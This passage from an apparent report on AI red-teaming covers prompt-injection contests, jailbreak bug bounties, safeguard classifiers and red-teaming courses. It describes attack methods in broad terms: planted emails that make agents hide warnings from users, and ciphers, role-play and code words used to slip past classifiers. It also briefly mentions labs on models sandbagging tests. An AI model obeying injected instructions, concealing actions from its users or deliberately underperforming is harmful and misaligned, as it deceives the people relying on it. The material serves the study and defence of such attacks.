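| Type of violation | Direct attacks (%) | Indirect attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Taking prohibited actions | 4.2 | 36.8 |
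| Adopting conflicting objectives | 7.0 | none tested |
| All | 5.7 | 27.1 |

The overall averages cover different mixes of tasks, but indirect attacks did better than direct ones in all three categories that included both. One likely reason is that an agent has to read outside material to do its job, and a model can't reliably tell that material from its instructions.

The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. A single attempt made the models break their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios. With ten attempts per scenario, the figure approached 100 percent for most models. Because these attacks had already worked on at least one model, the result shows what a person could do with a good collection of attacks, not what a newcomer could do from scratch. A contest's archive is therefore a powerful tool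 for attackers, and who gets a copy matters a great deal.

### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

In a later contest, Gray Swan made the task harder by requiring participants to hide what they had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message tells the assistant to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

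Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios a language model also scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on how well it hid the attack, and the attack needed a score above 7. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted, and against Claude in 13.

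Some contest conditions made these rates higher than a real attacker could expect. Participants could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger, and the organisers had asked companies to switch off any extra filters. Other conditions understated the danger, because each attack had only one chance to work and couldn't adapt to the agent's response. Even a low success rate is a concern when attackers can easily make many attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, 200 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. In practice, the chances depend heavily on the scenario, since nobody broke Claude in 24 of them.

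Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model to see which carried over. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a free Chinese model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Beginners who practise on an easy model may therefore learn little that works on a hard one, while an attack that works on the hardest model will probably work on nearly all the others.

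The organisers used this result to decide what to publish. They released 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on the free ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything. The companies therefore got evidence they could act on, whereas outsiders could never confirm that this happened after the 2023 event. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, so those companies had a say in how it described their models.

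Gray Swan repeated the contest in the first quarter of 2026 and again in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October the company relaunched the Arena with its largest competition so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes. Participants attacked agents in the kind of software that companies sell, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November.

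### Who competes and who gets hired

The Arena's Discord channel has about 15,000 members, but far fewer compete in any one contest, and a few of them produce a large share of the successful attacks. In the concealment contest, one attack template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes, and all 63 versions came from one person.

Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* describes the 15,000 as security professionals. Many may be, but the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at getting models to break their rules. Forbes' example is Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, who started because he found it funny to see models fail and later came to think the testing was important. He entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than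 $10 a challenge.

Most people earn much less than that. Each of the two agent contests offered about $86 per participant, and the prizes went mainly to the best competitors, so money alone can't explain why so many people take part. For some, a contest is also a way into the field. Ayla Croft, who wrote about competing through power cuts in Puerto Rico in *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits*, later co-authored Zou and colleagues' paper.

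In 2023, Austin Carson of SeedAI told CyberScoop that paid AI red teaming was "an industry waiting to be built". Cattell argued that problems with the models would remain until more people knew how to test them (Crouse (2023), in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*). Three years later the industry exists, but Fredrikson told Fortune that fewer people are both able and willing to do the work. Anyone who could tell a convincing story had a chance against a chatbot, but attacking an agent may require someone to set up a test environment, understand which tools the agent uses and plant instructions where it will find them. The Discord community hasn't shrunk, but Fredrikson said it would have without a lot of effort from Gray Swan.

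The contest figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Participation fell from almost 2,000 in the spring 2025 contest to 464 in the concealment contest, but the prize fund was also less than a quarter of the size. Gray Swan also has an interest in the claim, because a shortage of skilled testers makes its own community more valuable to AI companies. The explanation is still plausible, because the 2023 event required no special skills and an 11-year-old could do well at it.

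Fredrikson thinks the field is still open to outsiders. He said an undergraduate, even one without a technical background, could probably become "pretty competent" without years of experience. The new Arena has beginner challenges that stay open between the big competitions, and certificates that people can show to employers. Gray Swan invites top performers to paid tests for its clients, some of them in private arenas under nondisclosure agreements. A contest result is probably better evidence of skill than a certificate for finishing lessons, because the participant has to find an attack that works on a current model.

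Companies have other sources of testers. Siva Kumar's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026) describes a Microsoft alliance that draws on universities and regional experts. OpenAI found existing methods too hard to scale, so it trained a model to do some of the attacking (*GPT-Red*, 2026).

Red teaming as a job can also be duller than the contests, and someone who enjoys outwitting chatbots might not stay in it long. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with people who do this work, some of them at outsourcing firms. One compared it to content moderation. Another was on a team of four, each watching for a different list of keywords.

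## Bug bounties for jailbreaks

In a bug bounty, a company offers rewards for reports of flaws in its own product, and it wants reports that its engineers can act on. OpenAI opened one in April 2023, with rewards of up to $20,000 for ordinary security bugs in products such as ChatGPT. It didn't pay for jailbreaks and asked anyone who had found one to use a separate form.

### Why ordinary bounties left jailbreaks out

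TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that problems such as jailbreaks "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A jailbreak report usually describes one of many possible wordings, and blocking that wording may achieve little, since random typos have revived old ChatGPT jailbreaks. An open offer would also attract many low-effort reports, as the $50 bounty at DEF CON did in 2024.

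Google gives a similar reason, that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A report can lead to a useful repair, but nobody can promise that the repair will hold against the next variation of the jailbreak. As of August 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) still excluded jailbreaks from any bounty or reporting programmes they had.

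OpenAI slightly widened what it pays for in March 2026, when it launched a second bounty, for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injections that make a victim's AI agent leak private data or do something harmful. The injection has to work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are still excluded, and OpenAI specifically rules out those that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. But it may pay, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a discrete fix.

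### What a jailbreak bounty pays for

Anthropic made a narrower offer in August 2024. It wanted universal jailbreaks, according to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. OpenAI later set up similar bounties.

The company selects participants from those who apply and gives them a fixed list of forbidden questions. Participants look for one method that makes the model answer all of them. The company pays if it judges that the answers are detailed enough and that the method is universal.

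These companies apply the universal test because they expect serious misuse to take many exchanges with a model, and a single method that works every time would let an attacker avoid repeated refusals. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 (a report on a model's safety testing), OpenAI argues that substantial help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attack would take more effort and the model's work would get worse. OpenAI also expects somebody making a biological weapon to need repeated troubleshooting, so frequent refusals would be a real obstacle.

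The fixed list of ten questions is only a sample of what an attacker might ask, so a participant could tailor a method to those questions and a developer could tune its safeguards to them. Vetting keeps dangerous questions away from strangers and presumably helps the company tell testers from people who want the answers. But it favours applicants with a relevant job or record, so it may overlook people like the lawyer who performed best on Gray Swan's original Arena.

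### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

The first large test of this format involved a new kind of safeguard classifier. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the company starts with a "constitution", a list of principles that separates allowed content from forbidden content. The list allows a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many sample requests and answers, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains one classifier on these samples to check users' requests and another to check the model's replies.

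In the bounty, 183 active participants attacked prototype classifiers that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic counted people as active if they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody got detailed answers to all ten questions with a single jailbreak.

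The prototype had also refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run, so Anthropic built a cheaper and less strict version. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, this version cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and used 23.7 percent more computing power.

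Anthropic then ran a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025 with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Two days in, it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Of the 13,960 people who tried, 339 passed at least one level. Anthropic estimates that those 339 spent about 3,700 hours on it in total.

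No entrant passed every level in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged one method, by the two-person team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, to be universal. It called another borderline because the attacker had fed the model parts of an answer and reworked the method for some questions. The other two entrants got answers to all eight questions, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid all four entrants, for a total of $55,000.

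An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and decided whether the two shared enough detail. It refused to grade about 1 percent of answers overall and 10 percent on the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that a better grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26 percent of submissions, and it regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped one level short. This small error rate matters less than the decision about what counts as universal. Anthropic made that decision alone, and it determined whether there was one success or four.

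For the next round, in May 2025, Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 and went back to inviting participants. They attacked an unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). When the round ended, the company moved them to a new bounty for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports from people who had come across universal jailbreaks for biological threats on public forums.

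### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI ran its first biology bounty in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts (*Bio bug bounty*). In September it repeated the offer for GPT-5 (*GPT-5 bio bug bounty*). The attack had to start from a new chat and avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation system.

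OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April with five questions instead of ten. It covered the model only in Codex Desktop, the company's coding application. The reward was still $25,000, again for the first finder only. OpenAI dropped the fixed second prize and said only that it might make smaller awards for partial success. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, reply and finding, as well as their communications with the company.

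Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, mostly criticised these terms. Commenters objected that participants couldn't speak about their work and had no recourse if OpenAI rejected it, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report a jailbreak. One said the task matched their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". Some also thought the payment was low for a company of OpenAI's size. A comment thread is weak evidence about what skilled testers did, since people who were happy with the terms had less reason to post.

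In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) changed two of the things people had complained about but kept the NDA. It doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6, and turned the occasional rounds into a permanent private programme with rolling applications.

### Pay for jailbreaks and for ordinary flaws

OpenAI's pay for conventional security flaws has risen faster than the safety bounty. The company raised its top security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In November 2026 it added bonuses for clear reports and returning researchers, which can bring the total to $172,000. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, adds that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The safety bounty figure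 used for this comparison comes from reporter Tom Quinn.

| Bounty | What it pays for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security, November 2026 | Conventional flaws in its software | $30,000 base for a critical flaw in a core product; $100,000 if exceptional; $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety, March 2026 | Hijacked agents and similar abuse | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 |
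| Anthropic classifiers, May 2025 | A universal jailbreak | $25,000 |

A universal jailbreak can earn more than most critical software flaws, but the odds of collecting the full reward differ. A conventional bounty can pay the first person to report each of the many separate bugs in a piece of software. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI promised the full reward to only one person, however many different universal jailbreaks people found.

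Who gets hurt explains at most part of the gap between the maximum rewards. A serious software flaw can expose a company's own data and customers, whereas the victims of a jailbreak are usually strangers. But hijacked agents also harm customers, and they have the lowest maximum reward in the table. Perhaps OpenAI expects so many reports of them that it doesn't need to offer more.

### Report, publish or sell

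Someone who has found a universal jailbreak can report it, publish it or sell it. Leaving conscience aside for a moment, the value of each choice to the finder is roughly

value = (chance of payment × payment) + credit − expected legal cost

Credit is the value of public recognition to a person's reputation and future work. The expected legal cost is the probability of legal trouble multiplied by what that trouble would cost. It should be close to zero for bounty participants, because they have permission to attack the model. Other people have less protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that promises not to pursue security researchers may not apply where a company has excluded jailbreaks.

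In the following example, the $25,000 is the GPT-5.5 reward and all other figures are invented. The finder is in a bounty programme that allows publication after a fix, and would get the credit whether or not the developer paid.

| Choice | Chance of payment | Payment | Credit | Expected legal cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 60% | $25,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $21,000 |
| Publish at once | – | $0 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
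| Sell | 50% | $40,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Reporting is easily the best choice here. If the developer demands permanent silence, the finder loses the $6,000 of credit, but reporting is still worth $15,000. If the finder may publish later but has only a 20 percent chance of payment, reporting is worth $11,000, slightly more than selling. If the developer demands silence and the chance of payment is also 20 percent, reporting is worth $5,000 and is the worst of the three options.

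Doubling the reward to $50,000, as OpenAI did, would make reporting worth $10,000 again, the same as selling. The developer could do slightly better without spending more by keeping the reward at $25,000 and letting finders publish jailbreaks it rejects. Reporting would then be worth 0.2 × $25,000 + 0.8 × $8,000, or $11,400. The drawback is that the public would see jailbreaks the developer had judged too weak to pay for, perhaps wrongly. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks pays nothing but allows coordinated publication. In this example that would be worth $6,000, more than a 20% chance of a $25,000 bounty with permanent silence.

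Most finders would presumably refuse to sell to a criminal at any price. Their real alternative is publishing, and if reporting required permanent silence, they would do better to report only if the chance of payment were above 32 percent. The calculation also ignores harm to other people, which for a working biological jailbreak could matter far more than any of these sums. The calculation is most useful for predicting what less scrupulous finders will do. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may have a reason to sell on a black market.

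People deciding whether to start looking for a jailbreak face worse odds, because they may find nothing. In Anthropic's public challenge, the $55,000 comes to less than $15 for each hour the 339 more successful entrants spent, and nearly all of them earned nothing. A professional tester could earn more elsewhere, so a bounty on these terms has to rely on people who enjoy the work or want recognition, and an NDA takes away much of the recognition.

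### What participants learn

Bounties also give entrants practice at attacking. The automated grader in the public challenge showed entrants whether an answer contained enough dangerous detail, so they could adjust the attack and try again. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slower and much harder. The classifiers also stayed the same all week, whereas in normal use the company could have investigated people who kept triggering them and updated the defence.

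These conditions exposed weaknesses quickly, which made them useful to Anthropic and also good for learning. Entrants found out immediately whether an attack had worked, as Gandalf players do when they enter a password, but they were attacking a system built to stop real weapons advice. They learned which ways of disguising a request worked. Others learned this too, because Anthropic published the broad types, including ciphers, role-play and harmless code words for dangerous chemicals.

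In invitation-only rounds, the developer trains a smaller group more thoroughly. Anthropic invited its 2024 participants back in 2025 and said it limited the numbers so it could give timely feedback. OpenAI says the private firms it hires to attack its models also learn how its safeguards work and improve their methods over several launches. An NDA can stop these testers from publishing their findings, but they keep the skills they gained. Neither company has reported how much its testers improved.

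### When nobody wins

A bounty that nobody wins is limited evidence that a model is safe. In Anthropic's challenge, one of the 339 entrants who passed a level, about 0.3 percent, found a universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 people in the earlier bounty, which nobody won, had independently had the same chance, there would still have been a 58 percent chance that all of them failed. Even with a 1.6 percent chance each, they would all have failed about one time in 20. The two groups faced different questions and, it seems, different versions of the classifiers, so this isn't an estimate of how strong the prototype in the earlier bounty was. But the earlier result can't show that the prototype was any harder to break than the system that was jailbroken a few months later.

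The result also depends on who takes part and what they can see. Before the release of GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute could see the exact safety policy, the monitoring model's reasoning and live feedback from the classifiers. It found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Ordinary attackers don't have that access, so they would probably need longer to find them.

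The results looked better for the next major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing firms, which had some inside information about the safeguards, found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria. But OpenAI's own searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and the internal policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and the company added defences against them. It still thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model of this kind, and says it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

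## Courses, certificates and university classes

Contests and bounties mostly reward people who already know how to attack a model. Courses offer to teach the skill from the beginning, and many end with a certificate that students can show employers. Most sellers market to people who work in security or software, though some also market to product managers, executives and government officials.

### What is on sale

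Sander Schulhoff, who organised the HackAPrompt contest, built a course around it through his company, Learn Prompting. Schulhoff's *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass* describes the 2025 version, in which up to 150 people at a time met online for four weeks and paid $1,495 each. By December 2026 the company was selling recorded lessons and a certificate exam, according to its *AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)*. Exam candidates have 24 hours to work through questions and practical challenges on prompt injection, jailbreaks and defences.

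Companies that train ordinary hackers now sell similar courses. OffSec's *AI-300* also ends with a 24-hour practical exam. Hack The Box, a site where people practise hacking, launched its certificate in April 2026 (*Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE*, 2026). Google helped develop the course that leads to it, *AI Red Teamer*, which has 230 sections. Candidates then spend seven days assessing a complex AI system and must hand in a professional report, according to Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*.

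*SEC536* is a three-day course from SANS, a large American training company. SANS's affiliate GIAC issues the matching certificate. GIAC currently sells the exam only with a course, but will open it to everyone on 9 February 2027. In the exam, candidates attack simulated systems while a supervisor watches, either online or at a test centre.

Security conferences sell short classes too. Amanda Minnich and Gary Lopez of Microsoft's AI Red Team taught a two-day class twice at Black Hat in Las Vegas in August 2025, according to Black Hat's *BHUS25 Training Map*. In another Microsoft class, Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice*, students could examine real flaws the team had found in Microsoft products and see how the company fixed them. Few other teachers have such material. Black Hat's *BHA26 One Pager* lists the firm Tiny Code as the teacher of the AI red-teaming class at Black Hat Asia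 in April 2026. Apparently the same firm is a partner in Informa Connect's *Offensive Security for GenAI Models and Agent Systems*, a recorded course led by Minnich and Lopez.

The highest price in the table below is for DEF CON's *Strategic AI Penetration*, which ran for two days in August 2026. The lowest is for CyberWarFare Labs' *AI Red Team Analyst [AI-RTA]*, a self-study course with a release date of 6 August 2026.

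| Seller | Format | Price | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberWarFare Labs | Self-study, about 30 days | $29 (list price $49) | Certificate; exam details to follow |
| Learn Prompting | Recorded lessons, or exam alone | $1,199, or $299 | 24-hour practical exam |
| Informa Connect | Recorded lessons | $799 | None listed |
| OffSec | 50 to 100 hours of material | From $1,749 | 24-hour practical exam |
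| DEF CON | Two days in person | $3,500 | Optional timed contest, pass mark 80%, at extra cost |
| Hack The Box | Online course | Annual subscription | Seven-day test and written report |
| SANS | Three days, or 18 hours self-paced | Course fee, plus exam | Supervised practical exam |

GIAC charges $999 for most exams at this level, although its price list doesn't yet include the new one.

The $29 course and the $3,500 class list many of the same attacks, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and poisoning the data a model learns from. The price difference is presumably mostly for the class's two days of in-person teaching.

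### One syllabus, step by step

SANS names every lab in its course, so it is possible to follow what a student does.

The course begins with how language models process text and why that leaves them open to attack. SANS explains this much as David C does, saying that models don't separate instructions from data. Students then look for AI services that a company has left exposed, work out which model it uses and map every place where an outsider's text could reach that model. The syllabus lists no separate unit on threat models, which set out who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they want, but this early work puts students in the position of an outsider attacking a company's AI system.

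Students practice the attacks in three sections of five labs each. The first section covers direct and indirect prompt injection, including planting false information in an assistant's memory or in documents it looks up. Students also alter images to fool a vision system. In the second section, they jailbreak models and get past safeguard classifiers, then attack the software around the model, such as a server left open to the internet or an interface that accepts settings users shouldn't be able to change.

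The third section covers agents and the tools they use. It also includes labs on models that agree with users too readily and on "alignment issues", such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test. Detecting that behaviour is still a research problem, so a short lab can do little more than introduce it. The self-paced version of the course takes 18 hours, an average of 72 minutes for each lab and its accompanying teaching, which is enough to try an attack with guidance but probably not to become good at it.

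Students practise on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on their own laptop and imitates a company's AI system. They keep the machine after the course, along with videos that show how to solve every lab. They don't need permission to attack it, and if they get stuck they can find out why. But every lab has a solution, whereas a professional tester can spend days on a part of a client's system that has no flaw.

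A tester also has to write up the results. SANS promises to teach students how to explain AI risks to the executives who pay for these systems, but none of the 15 labs or the seven exam objectives listed by GIAC is about writing a report. Hack The Box's report requirement is better preparation for the job. Learn Prompting tells candidates to practise describing a finding so that others can reproduce it, and to separate what they observed from what they assumed. The judges at DEF CON in 2024 had to coach participants in much the same habits.

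For the last step, defence, SANS pairs each attack with the design choice, control or warning sign that could have stopped it. But the lab titles are all about attacks, weaknesses or reconnaissance, not repairing a system. Students may therefore learn what the fix should be without having to build it, repeat the attack and check that honest users can still get their work done. Lakera's trial showed why this last check matters.

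### Repair, law and who may enrol

Course outlines give a rough idea of how sellers divide time between attack and repair, though sellers don't publish the hours. The most balanced is probably Fast Lane's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)*, a $2,199 online course in which two of the ten modules cover strengthening a system and responding to an incident. Schulhoff's 2025 class had a defence unit in its third week, which was the longest in the course at five items, but none of the live sessions had defence in its title. DEF CON's class had eight modules, including one on guardrails that focused mainly on getting past them and another that taught students to use AI in their own attacks, with demonstrations of voice cloning and deepfake video. CyberWarFare Labs' syllabus has no section on repairs.

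Courses can reasonably spend somewhat more time on attacks than on repairs, because penetration testers (people whom companies pay to break into their systems) usually leave the repairs to the client's engineers. Those engineers often know how to fix an ordinary software bug, but a prompt injection may have no complete fix. The client then needs advice on what the agent should be allowed to do, and a tester who has studied only attacks may have little to offer.

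Law and ethics get even less space. Neither SANS nor CyberWarFare Labs lists a unit on getting permission, the law or reporting flaws responsibly. DEF CON's class description mentions "ethical considerations", but these are biases, hallucinations and the difficulty of interpreting models, which have little to do with how students should behave. Learn Prompting's 2025 class offered a project on "a live chatbot or your own AI application" without mentioning that the chatbot's owner might object, though Learn Prompting now tells candidates to practise in an authorised environment.

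Instructors may well discuss permission in class without giving it a heading. SANS also suggests that students first take its general penetration testing course, which mainly teaches how to conduct a test. But it doesn't require that course, and someone who comes to SEC536 from data science might never be taught about permission.

None of these sellers advertises a background check. The entry requirements are mostly technical, such as some Python or a basic knowledge of web security, though CyberWarFare Labs also lists "curiosity". GIAC verifies candidates' identities, which helps ensure that the right person takes the exam but doesn't reveal what that person plans to do. A fee of several thousand dollars, often paid by an employer, probably keeps out most people with bad intentions, but a $29 fee doesn't. Anthropic and OpenAI are much more selective about who joins their private jailbreak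 bounties. The difference makes some sense, because bounty participants try to get real answers about dangerous weapons, while most course labs involve a made-up company's chatbot.

### What students learned in two university studies

Universities are better placed than commercial sellers to find out whether teaching works, because researchers can study their own students and have less reason to report only good results. Two projects from 2026 began to do so.

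*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared professionals with students at Carnegie Mellon University. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The field is older than chatbots and covers much more than prompt attacks.

The researchers first surveyed 12 professionals they found through a conference for women in cybersecurity and the university's alumni message board. Five had come across security flaws in machine-learning projects at work. Seven said they kept up with new threats, mostly through social media, and nobody mentioned capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises as a source. When asked how companies should improve, some suggested hiring attackers to test systems and others suggested training the engineers who build them.

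Kakkad and colleagues also report that people with a background in security were more concerned about these attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. Two problems weaken this finding. In the questionnaire printed with the paper, the item used to measure concern is about whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem", so either the numbering is wrong or the survey measured something other than concern. The researchers also ran six tests on the answers of 12 people without applying the usual correction for multiple tests. With that correction, only the result for people who had studied privacy would have remained significant.

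For the second part, 15 students tried two CTF challenges, with 15 minutes for each. In the first, they kept typing sentences into a program that sorts bakery products until it was at least 80 percent confident about six test cases. In the second, they had to carry out a data poisoning attack by feeding a bakery's chatbot misleading text so that it would learn to mistake a best-selling cookie for something else. The chatbot used an older kind of machine learning, not a large language model.

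Twelve of the 15 students solved the first challenge and none solved the second. The first only showed how a program learns from its users, so no student completed the attack that the exercise was meant to teach. The researchers had advertised for "security or CTF enthusiasts", and 14 of the 15 had played CTFs before. About half said that 15 minutes was enough time for the second challenge, even though none of them had solved it.

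The researchers asked students for their opinions before and after. Afterwards, more students thought that CTFs were a good way to learn subjects such as machine learning, and more saw a connection between machine learning and security. Their interest in machine learning stayed the same, and they agreed slightly less strongly that CTFs were good for learning security. Kakkad and colleagues conclude that the approach "effectively engages interest". The students do seem to have liked it, but the study did not test their knowledge or compare them with a group that learned the same material from a lecture. It is therefore unclear whether a lecture or a good textbook would have worked as well.

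### When students can ask an AI

Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, studied exercises in which students use AI to solve ordinary hacking puzzles rather than attack it. The results still matter for courses on prompt attacks because students in those courses can also use AI for help.

The study covers contests held with CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity event. In 2025, 299 people entered, including 29 beginners who took part through a class. The beginners had five weeks to build an AI agent to solve five puzzles that the organisers knew ChatGPT could solve. They also had live demonstrations and recorded walkthroughs. Seventeen of the 18 teams chose the simplest design, a single agent that tries a command, reads the result and tries again. Fourteen added restrictions, for example to stop the agent from reading the flag (the puzzle's answer) directly instead of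 working it out.

All 18 class teams handed in valid work. In the standard contest, which had no lessons, only 22 of the 75 enrolled teams produced a valid solution to at least one puzzle. The teaching probably helped, but the class also had easier puzzles and more time, so we can't tell from this comparison how much it helped.

Xi and colleagues then looked at 48 conversations that participants in the standard contest had with an AI model. In 29 of them, the model supplied the reasoning and the participant mostly asked for the next step or the full solution. These conversations averaged fewer than two rounds. The participant led the reasoning or shared it equally in only eight. GPT-5.2 classified the conversations, and two people who checked 15 of its labels agreed with 12, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the pattern is clear enough to worry a teacher.

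Teams that combined their own work with an autonomous agent solved an average of 7.7 of the 16 puzzles, compared with 2.7 for teams that only chatted with a model. But the first group had only three teams, and they may have been better to begin with.

The organisers required complete records of each solution so they could tell who had done what, and they rejected flags that appeared without any working. One rejected script went through several sensible steps and then printed a flag that somebody had typed into it. Half of the 2025 score was for creativity and 30 percent was for solved puzzles. Xi and colleagues say their records don't measure learning, and they plan to test students before and after future contests.

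A certificate examiner who checks only whether a candidate broke into the system can't tell whether the candidate understood the attack or an AI assistant suggested it. GIAC supervises its exam, which helps somewhat. Learn Prompting gives candidates up to 24 hours to work online, and its exam description doesn't mention supervision. Professional testers use AI at work, so banning it from an exam would be unrealistic, but an exam that allows it should probably make candidates explain and defend their findings.

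### Lasting skills and tricks that date

The argument for certificates starts from a shortage of skills. Kakkad and colleagues cite earlier interviews with 28 organisations, in which most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. An employer who wants to hire a tester often can't judge the applicants because nobody at the company knows the subject. A common exam helps with that, and it gives newcomers a list of things to learn beyond what is currently popular on Discord. A high rank in Gray Swan's Arena is good evidence that someone can break a current model, but weaker evidence that they can test a dull internal tool thoroughly and tell its owners what to change.

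Critics can reply that these exams reward tricks that soon stop working. For example, the jailbreaks people shared on Reddit in early 2023 rarely worked by the end of that year. Learn Prompting's certificate lasts only one year, according to its *AI Red Teaming & AI Security Masterclass*, so the company also treats the knowledge as something that goes out of date. That may not be the only reason for the limit, since renewals can also bring a seller more income.

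Formal courses often lag behind new attacks, according to *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Gabani and colleagues, 2026). The project keeps more than 650 old hacking challenges working, and a ten-year-old program still has the same bug. A teacher can't preserve a closed model this way, because its developer can change or withdraw it at any time. Course labs can use free models, which stay the same once downloaded, but students may then get used to easy targets. Attacks that beat an easy model can fail completely on a harder one, as Gray Swan's concealment contest showed.

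The criticism applies most to a course that consists mainly of jailbreaks, and less to the SANS course, where only one lab has "jailbreak" in its title and about half concern the software around the model. Badly set permissions and exposed servers were a problem long before chatbots and will probably remain one. The habit of asking where untrusted text can enter a system, and what the model could do with it, should also outlast any particular jailbreak's wording, and a student who has learned it can pick up the current tricks in a few days.

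A certificate with a long practical exam and a written report is reasonable evidence that its holder can carry out known attacks and explain them, but much weaker evidence that they can find a new kind of attack or help a client choose a defence that works. Hack The Box's certificate comes closest to this format. The $29 certificate from CyberWarFare Labs may be good value as a first course, but employers shouldn't give it much weight until the company explains what candidates have to do to earn it.

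Neither university study followed its students into jobs, and there seems to be no published research on what certificate holders do later. A fair trial wouldn't be very hard to run. Researchers could give certified and uncertified testers with similar experience the same unfamiliar application with planted flaws, and count how many each group found. They could then apply each tester's suggested fixes and have other people attack the fixed application with reworded prompts.

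It would be harder to show that employers' systems become more secure. A company that trains its staff will probably discover more flaws the following year, which could look like a decline in security from outside. Researchers would need an independent team to attack the company before and after the training, and to attack a similar company without training for comparison.

It would be hardest to find out whether any graduates use the methods for crime, because those who do will try to hide it. Sellers could at least publish how many certificates they have withdrawn for misconduct, though the number might be low only because nobody had checked.

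## How jailbreaks are reported, rated and published

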